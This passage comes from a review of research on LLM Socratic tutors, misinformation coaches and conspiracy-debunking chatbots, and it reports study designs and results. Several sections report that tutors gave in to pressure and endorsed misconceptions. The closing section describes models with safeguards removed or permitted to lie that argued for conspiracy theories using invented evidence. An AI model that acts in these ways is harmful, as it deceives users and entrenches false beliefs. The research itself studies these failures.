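Twenty people with university degrees then debated with LFTutor and with plain GPT-4o. The researchers chose people who had judged both passages in the study to be free of fallacies. Each person spent five to ten rounds with each tutor, in random order, and rated how well it had avoided each fault, with 5 as the best score.

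LFTutor's average ratings were higher than plain GPT-4o's on every measure, and significantly higher on all but repetition. It scored 3.10 against 1.75 for keeping its position, 4.20 against 2.65 for asking for evidence, and 4.15 against 3.35 for helping people understand fallacies. Ten of the 20 participants noted that LFTutor stayed focused, and six noticed that plain GPT-4o was easy to persuade. Participants didn't compare LFTutor with the GPT-4o that had the list of faults, so the ratings don't show whether people would notice the benefit of the four steps over better instructions.

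People also used a wider range of tactics than the simulated students, including emotional appeals such as "You don't care about my opinion". The simulated students argued more consistently and repeated themselves more. This may be why the tutors differed less in repetition when they talked to people.

Nobody tested whether the participants got better at spotting fallacies. The only evidence that they learned anything is their own ratings of how helpful the tutor was. The debates can't show whether LFTutor changed anyone's mind either, because the participants were told to defend the passage throughout.

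*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on LLM tutors and found many studies of teaching quality but far fewer that measured what people learned, and especially few that tested them on new topics or after a delay. The studies with human students suggest that LLM tutors can improve learning, but the results depend on how the tutor teaches, how engaged the student is and how researchers measure learning.

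Some stronger tests come from school subjects. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in UK classrooms of LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching. Human tutors supervised its messages. After a session with LearnLM, students answered the first question of the next unit correctly 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% after a session with a human tutor alone. The margin of error on this difference ranged from 1.4 points in favour of the human tutors to 12.4 points in favour of LearnLM.

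*Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?* (2026) compares two tutors in a graduate robotics course. For six weeks, 66 students used either a Socratic tutor or one that helped them write better requests to an LLM. Then 52 students used an unrestricted LLM for a three-week project. The groups did similarly well on tasks while they had the tutors, but they differed in what they learned and in how they later used the LLM. Students found the Socratic tutor less efficient, although the researchers concluded that it helped them develop the ability to learn with an LLM. Checking an argument in the news is rarely as easy as checking whether a robotics program works.

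### Refutation, impasse and guided discovery

LFTutor chooses its next move by looking for the missing part of an argument. The chatbot in *Socratic Method Revisited* (Hashemi Tonekaboni and Soleymani, Hawaii International Conference on System Sciences, 2026) instead follows the stages of a classical Socratic dialogue. Each stage has its own agent, an LLM with a particular role. The chatbot is designed to help people think through open questions in research and business.

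| Stage | Greek name | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Refutation | Elenchus | Questions the user's assumptions and evidence |
| Impasse | Aporia | Presents a conflict that makes the user doubt the original claim |
| Guided discovery | Maieutics ("midwifery") | Offers hints and comparisons to help the user form a better claim |
| Synthesis | Dialectic | Draws the discussion together and asks how to apply it |

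The dialogue starts with refutation. After each reply, a fifth agent selects which of the others speaks next, so the conversation can return to an earlier stage.

In one example, a graduate student claims that many citations show a paper is important and of high quality. The refutation agent asks about papers that other researchers cite only to criticise. The student excludes those, and the impasse agent replies that a popular paper can still be wrong. The guided-discovery agent then compares citations to a compass that sometimes points the wrong way. The student decides that citations are only one sign of quality, and that other researchers should also be able to reproduce the findings.

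The researchers evaluated the chatbot only through this example and a similar one about testing an app, not in a controlled study. They don't name the language model behind the agents. They acknowledge that scenarios can't replace experiments and suggest comparing the chatbot with strong alternatives, including on new problems given after a delay.

The second example also shows a weakness, which is that the impasse agent calls ordinary drawbacks contradictions. A developer offers to collect comments through a feedback form, and the agent objects that users may only complain. The developer suggests rewarding users for their comments, and the agent objects that some will reply just for the reward. An agent with the job of creating an impasse can find drawbacks like these in any plan. The developer finally decides to invite randomly chosen users, which should give a more representative sample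 but won't stop people from complaining.

Hashemi Tonekaboni and Soleymani recognise that a chatbot that seems purely adversarial could frustrate people and drive them away. They want the discomfort to be productive and the user to make the final judgment.

### When a tutor should give way

LFTutor starts from the conclusion that the passage is flawed, rather than leaving that judgment to the reader. In the sample conversations, its first message identifies the faulty part. Its instructions are to maintain its position and try not to be convinced. Even when its strategy is to ask for evidence, it must first point out a flaw in the reader's reply. Its questions therefore mostly defend an answer it has already given the reader.

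This can be a good way to teach if the tutor is right, but sometimes the student has a valid point. In one passage, a politician says that "we won the Cold War because we invested in national security" and also credits political will and good decisions. GPT-4o, given the list of faults, objected that other factors had mattered too. The simulated student replied that the politician could have meant that investment was one important cause among several. GPT-4o accepted this, and the two agreed for the rest of the conversation.

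By the researchers' criteria, GPT-4o failed because it gave up its position. But the student's interpretation was reasonable, since people often say "because" without meaning that there was only one cause. When another simulated student made the same point, LFTutor kept its position by repeatedly demanding proof that investment had been decisive "alone, without other influences", which is a stronger claim than the politician made in the passage.

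One human participant ran into the same problem while defending a claim that a president had made America less safe by rushing into a war and pushing allies away. The participant argued that the president's actions were a major cause, and that nobody could analyse every factor in international politics. LFTutor replied that the argument needed proof that "these actions alone" had significantly reduced safety, a standard almost no everyday argument could meet.

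LFTutor never mentioned a more basic problem with the participant's case. The case relied on American spending on the war in Ukraine and the risk of nuclear war with Russia, but the passage came from a collection of debates that ended in 2020. The tutor could have conceded the point about multiple causes and still corrected the participant about which war the politician meant.

Even with newer models, there is also a risk that the tutor gives in too easily when a student pushes back. Kasneci and Kasneci tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, on common misconceptions in six subjects, including physics and economics. In each conversation, a simulated student stated a misconception, heard the tutor's response and then pressed the tutor to agree. The table shows how often the tutor then endorsed the misconception or blurred the correction.

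| Type of pressure | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Using advanced terms that don't apply at this level | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| Appealing to an authority, such as class notes | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Pleading not to be told they are wrong | 18.1% | 8.9% |

Both models gave way about 14% of the time overall. Two LLMs judged the replies, and the researchers settled their disagreements. The true rate may be higher, because the researchers also checked 98 replies that both LLMs had passed and found 10 failures. If the same share held for all such replies, the overall rate would be about 23%. This is still far below the 85% in the GPT-4o pilot, but the tutor in that pilot faced up to ten rounds of pressure instead of one.

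Kasneci and Kasneci accept that a tutor may have good reasons to soften a correction, since harsh feedback can discourage students. The tutor may also be right to follow a teacher's notation or way of framing a subject. They count a reply as a failure only if the tutor validates or blurs a mistake that it should have corrected. Such failures are fairly easy to identify when the mistake is in basic physics, but much harder when the student is discussing a politician's explanation of why the Cold War ended.

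In these tests, the student always defends something the researchers have classed as wrong, so a tutor that never agreed with anyone would get a perfect score for keeping its position. A fairer test would also include students with sound arguments and check whether the tutor concedes to them.

A tutor could also insist on a narrower point than the conclusion. In the wildfire example, it could agree that the number of fires has fallen but maintain that this doesn't show whether they do less damage. The reader would have to find a better reason or look up the area burned, and the tutor could accept either conclusion if the evidence supported it.

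Shi and colleagues strongly advise using LFTutor only on established examples of fallacies, because using it on arguments of uncertain validity could spread misinformation. Under this advice, readers could use it to practise on old debates but not to question a new article.

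## Socratic coaches for news and disinformation

A news coach has a harder task than LFTutor because users bring it posts they have just seen, which may not have been fact-checked. In 2020, before LLMs could hold such a conversation reliably, one team avoided the problem by writing the questions and answers in advance.

### Scripted conversations about fallacies

*Developing misinformation immunity* (Musi, Carmi and colleagues, 2023) describes two chatbots: Fake News Immunity, for the public, and Vaccinating News, for journalists and others who publish news. Both focus on misinformation, which can mislead even when nobody intends it to, rather than on deliberate disinformation.

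Misinformation sometimes contains accurate facts. Just after Joe Biden's inauguration, for example, Amazon offered to help the US government distribute Covid-19 vaccines. A tweet suggested that the company had waited so that Biden would get the credit instead of Donald Trump. The tweet was right about when Amazon made the offer, but the timing doesn't show why the company made it then.

To find realistic examples, the researchers labelled 1,500 news items that five fact-checking organisations had examined in 2020. Ten fallacies accounted for the misleading ones, including cherry-picking and making a claim without evidence. The team chose 20 items for Fake News Immunity and 16 for Vaccinating News.

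Fake News Immunity works in three steps:

1. The user judges how reliable a news item is and explains why. They can also see the fact-checker's verdict.
2. A cartoon Socrates asks critical questions about other items, such as whether the evidence shown is all the evidence there is. The user answers yes or no.
3. If the answer is wrong, the chatbot explains the right one.

Two other characters join in, Aristotle to explain ideas and Gorgias to make provocative remarks. In Vaccinating News, the user plays a journalist who has to choose headlines and sources and defend each choice.

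A scripted chatbot can't invent facts or give in to a persuasive user, as GPT-4o did when it acted as a tutor. But it also can't discuss a post its designers never saw or use an answer like "it depends". Of the 211 people who completed a feedback questionnaire, 85 agreed that they sometimes hadn't felt ready to choose yes or no.

### What people did with the scripted chatbots

The two chatbots had 1,700 users, who stayed for an average of 3 minutes and 14 seconds. Musi and colleagues estimate that each news item takes about two minutes, so a typical visit covered one or two. Half of those who completed the questionnaire had checked three or four items, so the respondents were probably more engaged than most users.

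Although the game was built around questions, their favourite character was Aristotle, who explained things. They liked him mainly for being knowledgeable. He got 42% of the vote, followed by Socrates with 36% and Gorgias with 22%.

In a separate survey, 142 crowdworkers used the chatbots for 15 minutes and then rated the effect on their own thinking. About 77% agreed that they had reflected more deeply on the news, and 71% agreed that they had changed some initial assumptions. The survey had no comparison group and relied on self-reports.

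The researchers also ran a small pilot over Zoom. Ten people were due to use Fake News Immunity for 15 minutes and another ten to read a booklet about the same fallacies, though three did not finish. Participants rated their belief in five news claims from 0 to 100 before and after. Average belief in the claims fell from about 33 to 29 with the chatbot and from 31 to 28 with the booklet. Neither drop was statistically significant, and a drop isn't necessarily an improvement, since the claims varied in reliability.

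Musi and colleagues argue that belief ratings are the wrong test, because someone can learn to be suspicious of claims about causes and still reasonably believe one until they find contrary evidence. The researchers therefore also asked people to explain their ratings.

One participant rated the claim that "Biden gave Americans the cheapest gas prices on Earth" at 30 before using the chatbot and 31 afterwards. At first, they explained that they would have heard more about it if it were true. Afterwards, they pointed out that the post compared only a few countries and gave no evidence that Biden was responsible for the prices. Their reasoning improved, but measuring only belief would not have revealed it. The researchers don't report how many people improved in this way.

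Their explanations also changed, though less clearly for the better. Before the session, people in both groups mostly commented on the source, and afterwards they paid more attention to the content. That could discourage lateral reading, since someone examining the wording of a post has less reason to leave the page.

### TITAN

TITAN was a European Union research project that built an AI coach for posts and articles that users choose. It ran from September 2022 to August 2025 with a budget of about €5.7 million, according to the Vrije Universiteit Brussel's page *AI for Citizen Intelligent Coaching against Disinformation*.

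CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, published *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, which covers the year to August 2023 and describes a first prototype that followed fixed rules. The prototype started from a news article and adapted its questions to an assessment of the user's critical thinking and to the warning signs the user wanted to investigate.

The later version uses LLM. CORDIS's *When AI also becomes a disinformation ally* describes how it works:

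1. The user submits a suspicious link or post.
2. A detection program looks for signs of disinformation, such as pseudoscience or attempts to polarise readers. The team trained it on existing datasets, articles labelled by people, handwritten dialogues and data from the project's workshops and pilots.
3. The chatbot uses these signs to start a dialogue. It might ask what the source is, but it doesn't declare the content true or false.

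Unlike LFTutor, the coach can therefore base its questions on the post as well as on the user's replies.

*Cultivating Media Critical Thinking with a Socratic AI Coach* (Katsamori, Papachristou and colleagues, 2025) explains the method behind these questions. The coach, which uses retrieval-augmented generation, first asks about the source ("WHO") and the manipulative tactics in the content ("WHAT"), such as conspiracy thinking, polarisation and attempts to discredit opponents.

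Katsamori and colleagues want to solve what they call the inert skill problem, in which people who can think critically often fail to do so when a post makes them emotional. Learning to recognise emotional appeals as a tactic might prompt them to slow down.

But a manipulative tactic is only a warning sign that a post may be false. An accurate evacuation notice may be frightening and urge people to share it. False statistics can also appear in calm, well-written articles. A coach that mostly shows people manipulative posts could make them suspicious of emotional language in general. One winning idea from TITAN's design competition for young people would help by letting users compare accurate and manipulated versions of the same news story.

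The project produced two versions of the coach. The Individual Edition is a set of browser extensions and an Android app for everyday use. The Community Edition is a web application that lets classrooms and similar groups analyse information together, map arguments and discuss evidence. It can also suggest lessons and adapt to a user's earlier conversations.

### An example of a coaching conversation

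This conversation is made up, but it follows TITAN's method. A user submits a post with a photo of a burning forest. The post claims that arsonists started 90% of this summer's fires in Canada and that the media are hiding this to promote climate policy. It urges everyone to share it before it disappears. The program detects a conspiracy theory.

The coach asks who runs the account and how they would know what started the fires. The user replies that the account has 200,000 followers. The coach asks whether having followers gives someone access to fire investigations. The user says it doesn't, and adds that the account mostly posts about politics. The coach then asks why the author might warn that the post will soon disappear. The user suggests the author wants people to share it before checking it.

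The user then asks outright whether the claim is true. The coach replies that it helps people check posts but doesn't rate them. It asks what evidence would settle the matter, and suggests looking up official figures on the causes of Canadian wildfires or searching for a fact-check of the 90% figure.

A user who follows this advice may find the answer in a minute. If they close the app instead, they have good reasons to distrust the post but still don't know how many fires were arson. They may assume the figure is false, although the conversation would have gone much the same way if it had been correct.

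Refusing to answer is easiest to defend when the evidence is unclear or the user is practising. If reliable figures are easy to find, the coach could show them after the user makes an initial judgment. Fake News Immunity did something similar by pairing the user's assessment with a fact-checker's verdict.

### Evidence from TITAN's pilots

More than 322 people joined sessions to help design TITAN, and more than 347 answered a survey about what users needed. The project tested the coach at universities in Flanders, with charities and other non-governmental organisations in central and south-eastern Europe, and with migrants and students in Italy.

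These numbers show that the designers consulted widely, but they don't measure whether anyone reasoned better. CORDIS describes two main pilots. One was a qualitative study of users' experience, and the other used surveys and system data to measure how much people used the coach. CORDIS's *Project Results* page also lists a final evaluation of the pilots, covering users' opinions and what encouraged or discouraged adoption. Neither page reports scores from before and after people used the coach, or a comparison with people who didn't use it.

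Some of the research came earlier in the design process. In a 2023 talk, Aline Duelen, who wrote *Socratic AI Against Disinformation* (2024) with Iris Jennes and Wendy Van den Broeck, described a workshop with 26 Belgian citizens. *Factors Complicating the Use of AI in Detecting Disinformation* (Bruns, 2023) summarises the talk's starting point, that researchers know some of the factors that help people detect disinformation but can't easily automate them. This is a good reason to involve the user, but it doesn't show that coaching works.

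Katsamori and colleagues ran a pilot with 12 people, using focus groups, questionnaires and discussion. They concluded that the Socratic approach was highly relevant for stimulating critical analysis, but found that people expected definitive answers, which the coach was designed not to give. A pilot this small can't establish that people learn, though it can reveal problems with a design.

TITAN's *Building Trusted Chatbots for Critical Thinking* (2025), an end-of-project policy brief, calls the system a "mature prototype and learning case", which seems fair.

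### Inoculation

Katsamori and colleagues call their method "dialogical inoculation". Inoculation, which the Bad News game also uses, exposes people to weakened versions of misleading arguments before they meet the real ones. The psychologist William McGuire developed the idea in the early 1960s by analogy with vaccines. He found that people who had first seen weak arguments against one of their beliefs were better at resisting a strong argument against it than people who had only read arguments in its favour.

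Inoculation makes people realise that someone may attack their belief (threat) and teaches them how to answer the attack (refutation in advance). In passive inoculation, people read the answers, while in active inoculation they come up with their own, which a chatbot can help them do by asking questions.

Inoculation can prepare people for a particular claim or for a technique. For example, someone could practise answering the claim that daily brushing damages teeth, or learn to recognise cherry-picking in any article. The two large analyses that disagreed about whether inoculation improves discernment mostly leave open how well it works as a conversation.

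### Conversational Inoculation

Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot called Forty in *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*. Forty, which ran on a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, defended common misconceptions and encouraged people to disprove them, ideally by looking for evidence.

The researchers recruited 65 people online and excluded four who failed an attention check. Each participant completed four lessons, one each on exercise and mental health, binge drinking, dental hygiene, and protecting nature. In each lesson, they rated how certain they were of a true claim on a 15-point scale, prepared for an attack on it, and rated it again. They then read a persuasive five-paragraph essay that misused citations to argue against the claim, and gave a final rating.

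Each person prepared in a different way for each lesson, and the researchers varied the order:

- **Reading.** They spent at least three minutes on an essay that supported the true claim without mentioning the misconceptions.
- **Writing.** They saw four misconceptions and wrote a refutation of each, using outside sources but not AI.
- **Chatbot.** They discussed the misconceptions with Forty.
- **No preparation.** They went straight to the second rating.

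The first column of results shows how much certainty people lost after reading the false essay. The second shows the total change from the first rating to the last. The third comes from a statistical model that accounts for differences between people and topics. A positive number in that column means people lost less certainty after the essay than with no preparation.

| Preparation | Change after false essay | Change over whole lesson | Benefit in the model |
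|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.18 | −2.23 | – |
| Reading | −1.80 | −0.54 | +0.45 |
| Writing | −1.62 | −1.64 | +0.04 |
| Chatbot | −0.50 | −1.35 | +0.32 |

In the first column, Forty did significantly better than no preparation, with a medium effect size (r = 0.33). Its advantages over reading and over writing were smaller (r = 0.2 for each) and not significant. An overall test of the four conditions was not significant either.

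Szabó and colleagues then subtracted the result each person got without preparation, to adjust for how easily that person was persuaded. After this adjustment, Forty was significantly better than both reading and writing.

This is puzzling, because the adjustment shouldn't affect a comparison of the same people. Suppose someone loses three points with no preparation, two after reading and one after talking to Forty. Reading saved them one point and Forty saved them two, so Forty is better by one point, as it was before the adjustment. Something else must have changed the result, such as which outliers the researchers removed.

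The averages also suggest that outliers affected the results. People became 0.24 points more certain while talking to Forty, then lost 0.50 points after the essay, which should make a net loss of 0.26. But the reported loss over the whole lesson is 1.35 points. Reading did best over the whole lesson, although none of the differences between pairs of conditions was significant.

The model deserves the most weight because topic mattered a lot, with people losing much more certainty about exercise and binge drinking than about dental hygiene. In the model, none of the three kinds of preparation was significantly better than no preparation. Forty's estimated benefit is 0.32 points, with a margin of error of about 0.75 in either direction, so the true benefit could be as much as a point or nothing.

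The chatbot Forty may help people resist a misleading essay, but it is not yet clear whether it does so better than a good article. The evidence is too mixed to support the claim that it "outperforms traditional methods", which appears in a heading of the University of Oulu's press release, *AI chatbot shows promise in combating health misinformation*.

The false essay came immediately after the preparation. Szabó and colleagues note that inoculation usually works better after a delay, so the study may have underestimated the benefit. But the essay used the same four misconceptions that people had just practised refuting, which made the test easier, so the study doesn't show whether they could handle a new argument.

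Like the tests of LFTutor, the study also rewarded stubbornness, because every belief was true and every attack on it was false.

### What Forty did when people wanted help

Forty responded to requests for help in different ways. When one participant asked for scientific information, it suggested a database and search terms. When another asked for resources, it replied that searching for them would strengthen the person's ability to counter misinformation. It let a third participant, who argued well but didn't want to do research, rely on their own reasoning.

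This flexibility is an advantage over a script. But when people gave answers like "ok", Forty had little to respond to, and a stronger model would have the same problem.

Forty's role also confused some people. It first defended a misconception and then praised people for disproving it, and one participant complained that it "seemed to change its position". Another reported losing a little confidence in a true belief. The researchers explained the false claims to everyone at the end, but someone who leaves a public chatbot halfway through might see only the misinformation.

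### Who would use a coach

Participants in Szabó and colleagues' study took an average of 75 minutes and received £12. They rated the lessons as about equally enjoyable and useful whichever kind of preparation they had. Some found Forty more interactive and engaging, and one asked to keep talking when it tried to end the conversation. Nine other people dropped out, two when they saw the writing task, one when they saw the chatbot and six before they started any task. Paid participants therefore don't seem to mind a coach, but the study doesn't show whether people would seek one out.

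The average visit to Musi and colleagues' chatbots lasted just over three minutes, which gives a better idea of voluntary use. That is enough time for perhaps one conversation like the one about arson, which may be enough to check an important post but isn't much practice.

TITAN's Individual Edition also depends on the user suspecting a post and submitting it. As with optional questions beside an article, people are unlikely to bother when a post confirms what they already believe. The coach could interrupt them automatically, but many would probably turn the interruptions off.

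People who do stop to check a post often want an answer, so a coach that replies with questions has to compete with assistants like Grok that give one. A stronger model could ask more relevant questions faster, but these people would still want an answer. The people most likely to choose a coach are those who want to practise, such as students, teachers and people who enjoy debating.

According to CORDIS, the TITAN team wants to use its coach more widely in structured educational settings, where it reports earlier success, and to develop more accessible formats to improve engagement and retention. CORDIS doesn't give figures for how many people came back to the coach.

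A teacher can make sure that students use the coach, but students may still not learn much from it. EU Policy Lab's *When AI meets classroom* (2025) describes a European Commission experiment that used classroom exercises rather than news. Socratic chatbots led to more interaction but not significantly better test results, and some students found them less helpful. Students also struggled to apply what they had learned to new problems without the chatbot. This is consistent with the decline in unaided judgment that Rani and colleagues saw with a persuasive chatbot.

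## Questioning a belief compared with arguing against it

Coaches like TITAN's ask people to examine their own reasons for believing something, while a persuading chatbot gives them evidence against the belief. Researchers have tried both approaches on conspiracy theories, which explain events as secret plots by powerful people and have a reputation for being hard to correct.

Suppose someone believes the moon landing was faked because the flag in the photographs seems to wave. A questioning chatbot could ask how they came to believe this, and how a flag should look where there is no wind. A persuading chatbot could explain the flag's appearance in one sentence, by telling them that a rod along the top edge held it out. The questions may lead the person to the same answer, make them realise they don't know how flags behave on the moon, or have no effect.

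### Street epistemology

Street epistemology is a way of discussing a belief by asking how someone came to hold it and how reliable their method of finding the truth is. Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024), in *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks*, explain that the goal is to understand why a person believes something, not to debate them. The books they cite on the method include Boghossian's *A Manual for Creating Atheists*, so not everyone who uses the method is neutral about what the other person should end up believing.

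The method might work because people tend to overestimate how well they can explain things, and become less confident when they try. Psychologists call this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth. The evidence that trying to explain something moderates people's views is mixed. Meyer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people supported a policy less after trying to explain how it would work, but also a later paper that reports three failed attempts to replicate the finding.

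Street epistemology takes long, individual conversations, so nobody had tested it on a large sample. An LLM makes such a test affordable.

### A chatbot that only asks questions

Meyer and colleagues surveyed 2,036 Americans in April 2024. Most rated their agreement with seven conspiracy theories from 0 to 10. One theory was that criminals had Jeffrey Epstein murdered to protect their network, and another was that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is hiding natural cures for cancer. The survey then picked a theory that the person had rated 6 or higher, preferably close to 8, so that they believed it but probably had some doubts. Each person did one of three tasks:

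- **Chatbot.** They talked for about five minutes with Chip, which ran on GPT-4. Chip asked how they had come to the belief, what reservations they had, and how they would view evidence against it. It had instructions to ask one question at a time, and the survey told people that it would not state facts or opinions.
- **Reservations.** They listed their doubts about the theory in a text box.
- **Reasons.** They listed their reasons for believing it.

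A separate group listed their reservations about a statement on food, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism.

Belief fell significantly in all four groups, and no group differed significantly from any other, so the chatbot did not do significantly better than asking people to list reasons or reservations in a text box. The researchers' regression, which covers 1,236 people, implies average falls of less than one point. Compared with the food group, belief fell 0.06 points more with the chatbot, 0.03 points more when people listed reasons, and 0.30 points more when they listed reservations, each with a margin of error of about 0.3 points.

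Every group reflected on something, so the study can't show how much belief would have fallen if people had rated the same statement twice without reflecting. The researchers found no significant fall in belief among people with the strongest general tendency to see conspiracies, or among those who said having an accurate view was extremely important to them. They suspect the question about accuracy actually measured how sure people were of being right.

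Two of the published conversations show what a questioner can and can't do without facts. A believer in the Epstein theory told Chip that they would accept undeniable proof that they were wrong. When Chip asked whether they were relying on any assumptions that the evidence didn't support, they answered "No". In the other conversation, Chip asked what had led the person to think the FDA was withholding cures, and they replied by complaining about crime in New York. When Chip asked how they would view evidence against the theory, they said they would look into it more, but Chip had none to show them. A newer model would probably be better at bringing the conversation back to the FDA, but it would still have no evidence to show them if its instructions ruled out stating facts.

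### A chatbot that argues with evidence

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) is the best-known test of the opposite approach, arguing against a belief. The study recruited 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described a theory in their own words and gave their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, then responded to that evidence over three rounds of conversation, with the aim of changing their minds.

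Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. The 20% is relative, so a person who began at 80 on the 100-point scale would typically end at about 64, still more convinced than not. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reports that a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the chatbot's claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false.

Several things could have caused this. The chatbot was polite and patient, it wrote a lot, people may have seen it as neutral, and it gave them facts.

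### Removing one ingredient at a time

The same three researchers later tried to separate these causes in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026). They repeated the dialogue with GPT-4, changing one feature at a time, and then ran a second experiment with GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. The two experiments had 2,193 participants in total.

| What the chatbot did | Average fall in belief (0–100) |
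|---|---|
| **First experiment (GPT-4)** | |
| Argued as in the 2024 study | 10.9 |
| Gave information without trying to persuade | 11.6 |
| Kept its replies short | 13.8 |
| Took part in what people were told was a debate | 11.9 |
| Argued after people were told it would try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| Tried to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment (GPT-5.2)** | |
| Argued as in the 2024 study | 14.6 |
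| Sent one personalised message, with no conversation | 11.8 |
| Discussed something else, such as cats and dogs | 1.4 |

In the first experiment, only the version without evidence did clearly worse than the original dialogue. Tone and length may still matter somewhat, because the experiment would often have missed differences smaller than about six points. The last row suggests that belief falls only a little when people just rate a statement twice, which is a rough guide to what Meyer and colleagues' missing comparison group might have shown.

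The version without evidence was not a questioning chatbot, because its instructions banned critical thinking and alternative explanations as well as facts, and told it to make clear that it thought the theory was false. A street epistemologist, by contrast, asks people to examine their reasons and withholds an opinion. The chatbot mostly used stories, comparisons and emotional appeals, such as asking people to think of the victims of 9/11.

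Other experiments varied who people thought they were talking to. In a preregistered experiment with 955 people, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* that facts reduced belief by similar amounts whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert. For conspiracy theories about health, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* that chatbots reduce these beliefs despite people seeing them as AI, not because of it.

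Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments and found that the dialogue lowered belief more among people who trusted AI more. But it still lowered belief by about 11 points among people whose trust was well below average.

### The missing comparison

No experiment seems to have compared the two approaches by randomly assigning conspiracy believers to either a chatbot that only asks questions or one that supplies evidence. Meyer and colleagues had no group that was given evidence, and Costello and colleagues had no group that was only asked questions.

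Belief appears to fall more with evidence (11 to 15 points out of 100) than with questioning (less than one point out of 10). But the studies differed in too many ways to show which works better. Meyer and colleagues chose the theories and looked for people with some doubts, while Costello and colleagues let people name their own theory and answered the exact reasons they gave.

The closest direct comparisons are the earlier experiments by Sabouri and colleagues and by Danry and colleagues. Sabouri's group found that evidence helped with factual claims and questions did not. Danry's group found that questions were better than explanations at helping people spot flawed logic.

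### The case that facts do the work

One can still argue from the existing research that questions add little and that a tool should simply tell people what is known. Most of the effect disappears without the evidence but remains without the conversation, and people who changed their minds mostly credit the facts.

Removing the evidence made the chatbot much less effective, but this shows only that evidence works better than stories and sympathy. An analysis of the conversations is slightly more relevant to comparing questioning with arguing. GPT-4o rated how much the chatbot's first message used each of 16 strategies, including Socratic questioning. Belief fell further when the chatbot relied more on facts and credible sources, but not when it relied more on building rapport or telling stories. Socratic questioning overlapped mainly with rapport and didn't form its own group, so the analysis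 can't isolate its effect. The chatbot was also trying to win an argument when it asked these questions.

The claim about conversation is mostly right too. One personalised message had an estimated 79% of the full dialogue's effect (margin of error 58% to 101%). But the message could be personalised only because the survey had already asked people what they believed and why. Those questions gave the chatbot something specific to answer, even if they didn't directly change the belief.

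The first experiment also offers a rough check on whether spelling out one's evidence weakens a belief. Some participants rated their belief before giving their evidence for it, and others afterwards. The second group started lower, at 80.5 compared with 82.5, but the difference could easily be due to chance. It is also small enough to be compatible with the modest effect of listing reasons in Meyer and colleagues' study.

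People who became less convinced mostly credited facts and logic. But they had just read a long series of facts, and nobody had offered them a good question for comparison.

When a chatbot lowers belief in a theory that others have already refuted, facts probably account for most of the effect. Questions may still add a lot, but nobody has tested what happens when a chatbot asks a good question first and then supplies the evidence.

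### When few facts are known

The argument is weakest for breaking news, when there may be no refutation to offer. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested this within days of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The two experiments had 472 and 1,042 participants, all of whom suspected a conspiracy.

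Talking to the chatbot lowered belief by about seven points more than discussing an unrelated topic, and by about six points more than reading a list of the known facts. The list therefore did very little, although a single message had worked well in the other study. The most likely explanation is that the message, unlike the list, answered each person's own reasons.

In conversations about Trump's attacker, about whom very little was known, the chatbot argued less from facts than it did with older conspiracy theories. It put more emphasis on what nobody knew yet and asked more open questions, such as "What kind of evidence would support or challenge your suspicions?" More was known about Kirk's killer, and in those conversations the chatbot asked questions about as often as usual.

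Belief fell by similar amounts in both cases, so questions may have partly made up for the missing facts. But the chatbot chose its own approach, and it also urged patience and recommended reliable sources, which could have had the same effect.

### A changed belief and better reasoning

People who prefer questions can reply that a chatbot may correct a belief without improving anyone's reasoning, which is also why belief change is a poor substitute for discernment. None of these experiments tested whether people could tell new true claims from false ones on their own.

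The closest is a follow-up by Costello and colleagues to their breaking-news experiments. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police caught another gunman. People who had argued with the chatbot about the first attempt had about half the odds of thinking the truth about the second would stay hidden. After the Kirk experiment, a similar follow-up about an attack on a Michigan church found no significant effect on beliefs about that attack, though people who had talked to the chatbot believed slightly less in conspiracy theories generally.

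This could mean that some people learned to ask for evidence, or just that they became quicker to dismiss conspiracies. A follow-up that included a real cover-up would help tell the two apart.

The reply can be overstated, however. The chatbot in the 2024 study was almost always accurate, and people who changed their minds more later described themselves as more willing to revise their beliefs. Someone who gives up a false belief after learning a relevant fact has reasoned well at least once, though this doesn't show whether they would do so without a chatbot to find the fact.

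### Evidence for false claims

Another reply is that a model can supply convincing evidence for false claims too. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot then argued for or against it. A separate check found that about nine in ten of the theories were false.

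| Model and instructions | Change when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The models had permission to lie in every row except the third. GPT-5.2 still mostly refused to promote the theories, and often argued against them instead. People's belief in the theories fell by 14 points, although the model was supposed to increase it.

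The reply is therefore largely right. In the first experiment, people even rated the chatbot's arguments as stronger when it was promoting a theory. One participant began at 49% confidence that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour, rose to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, and dropped to 10% after a second conversation corrected it. This is an extreme case, but the participant does not seem to have weighed the evidence carefully.

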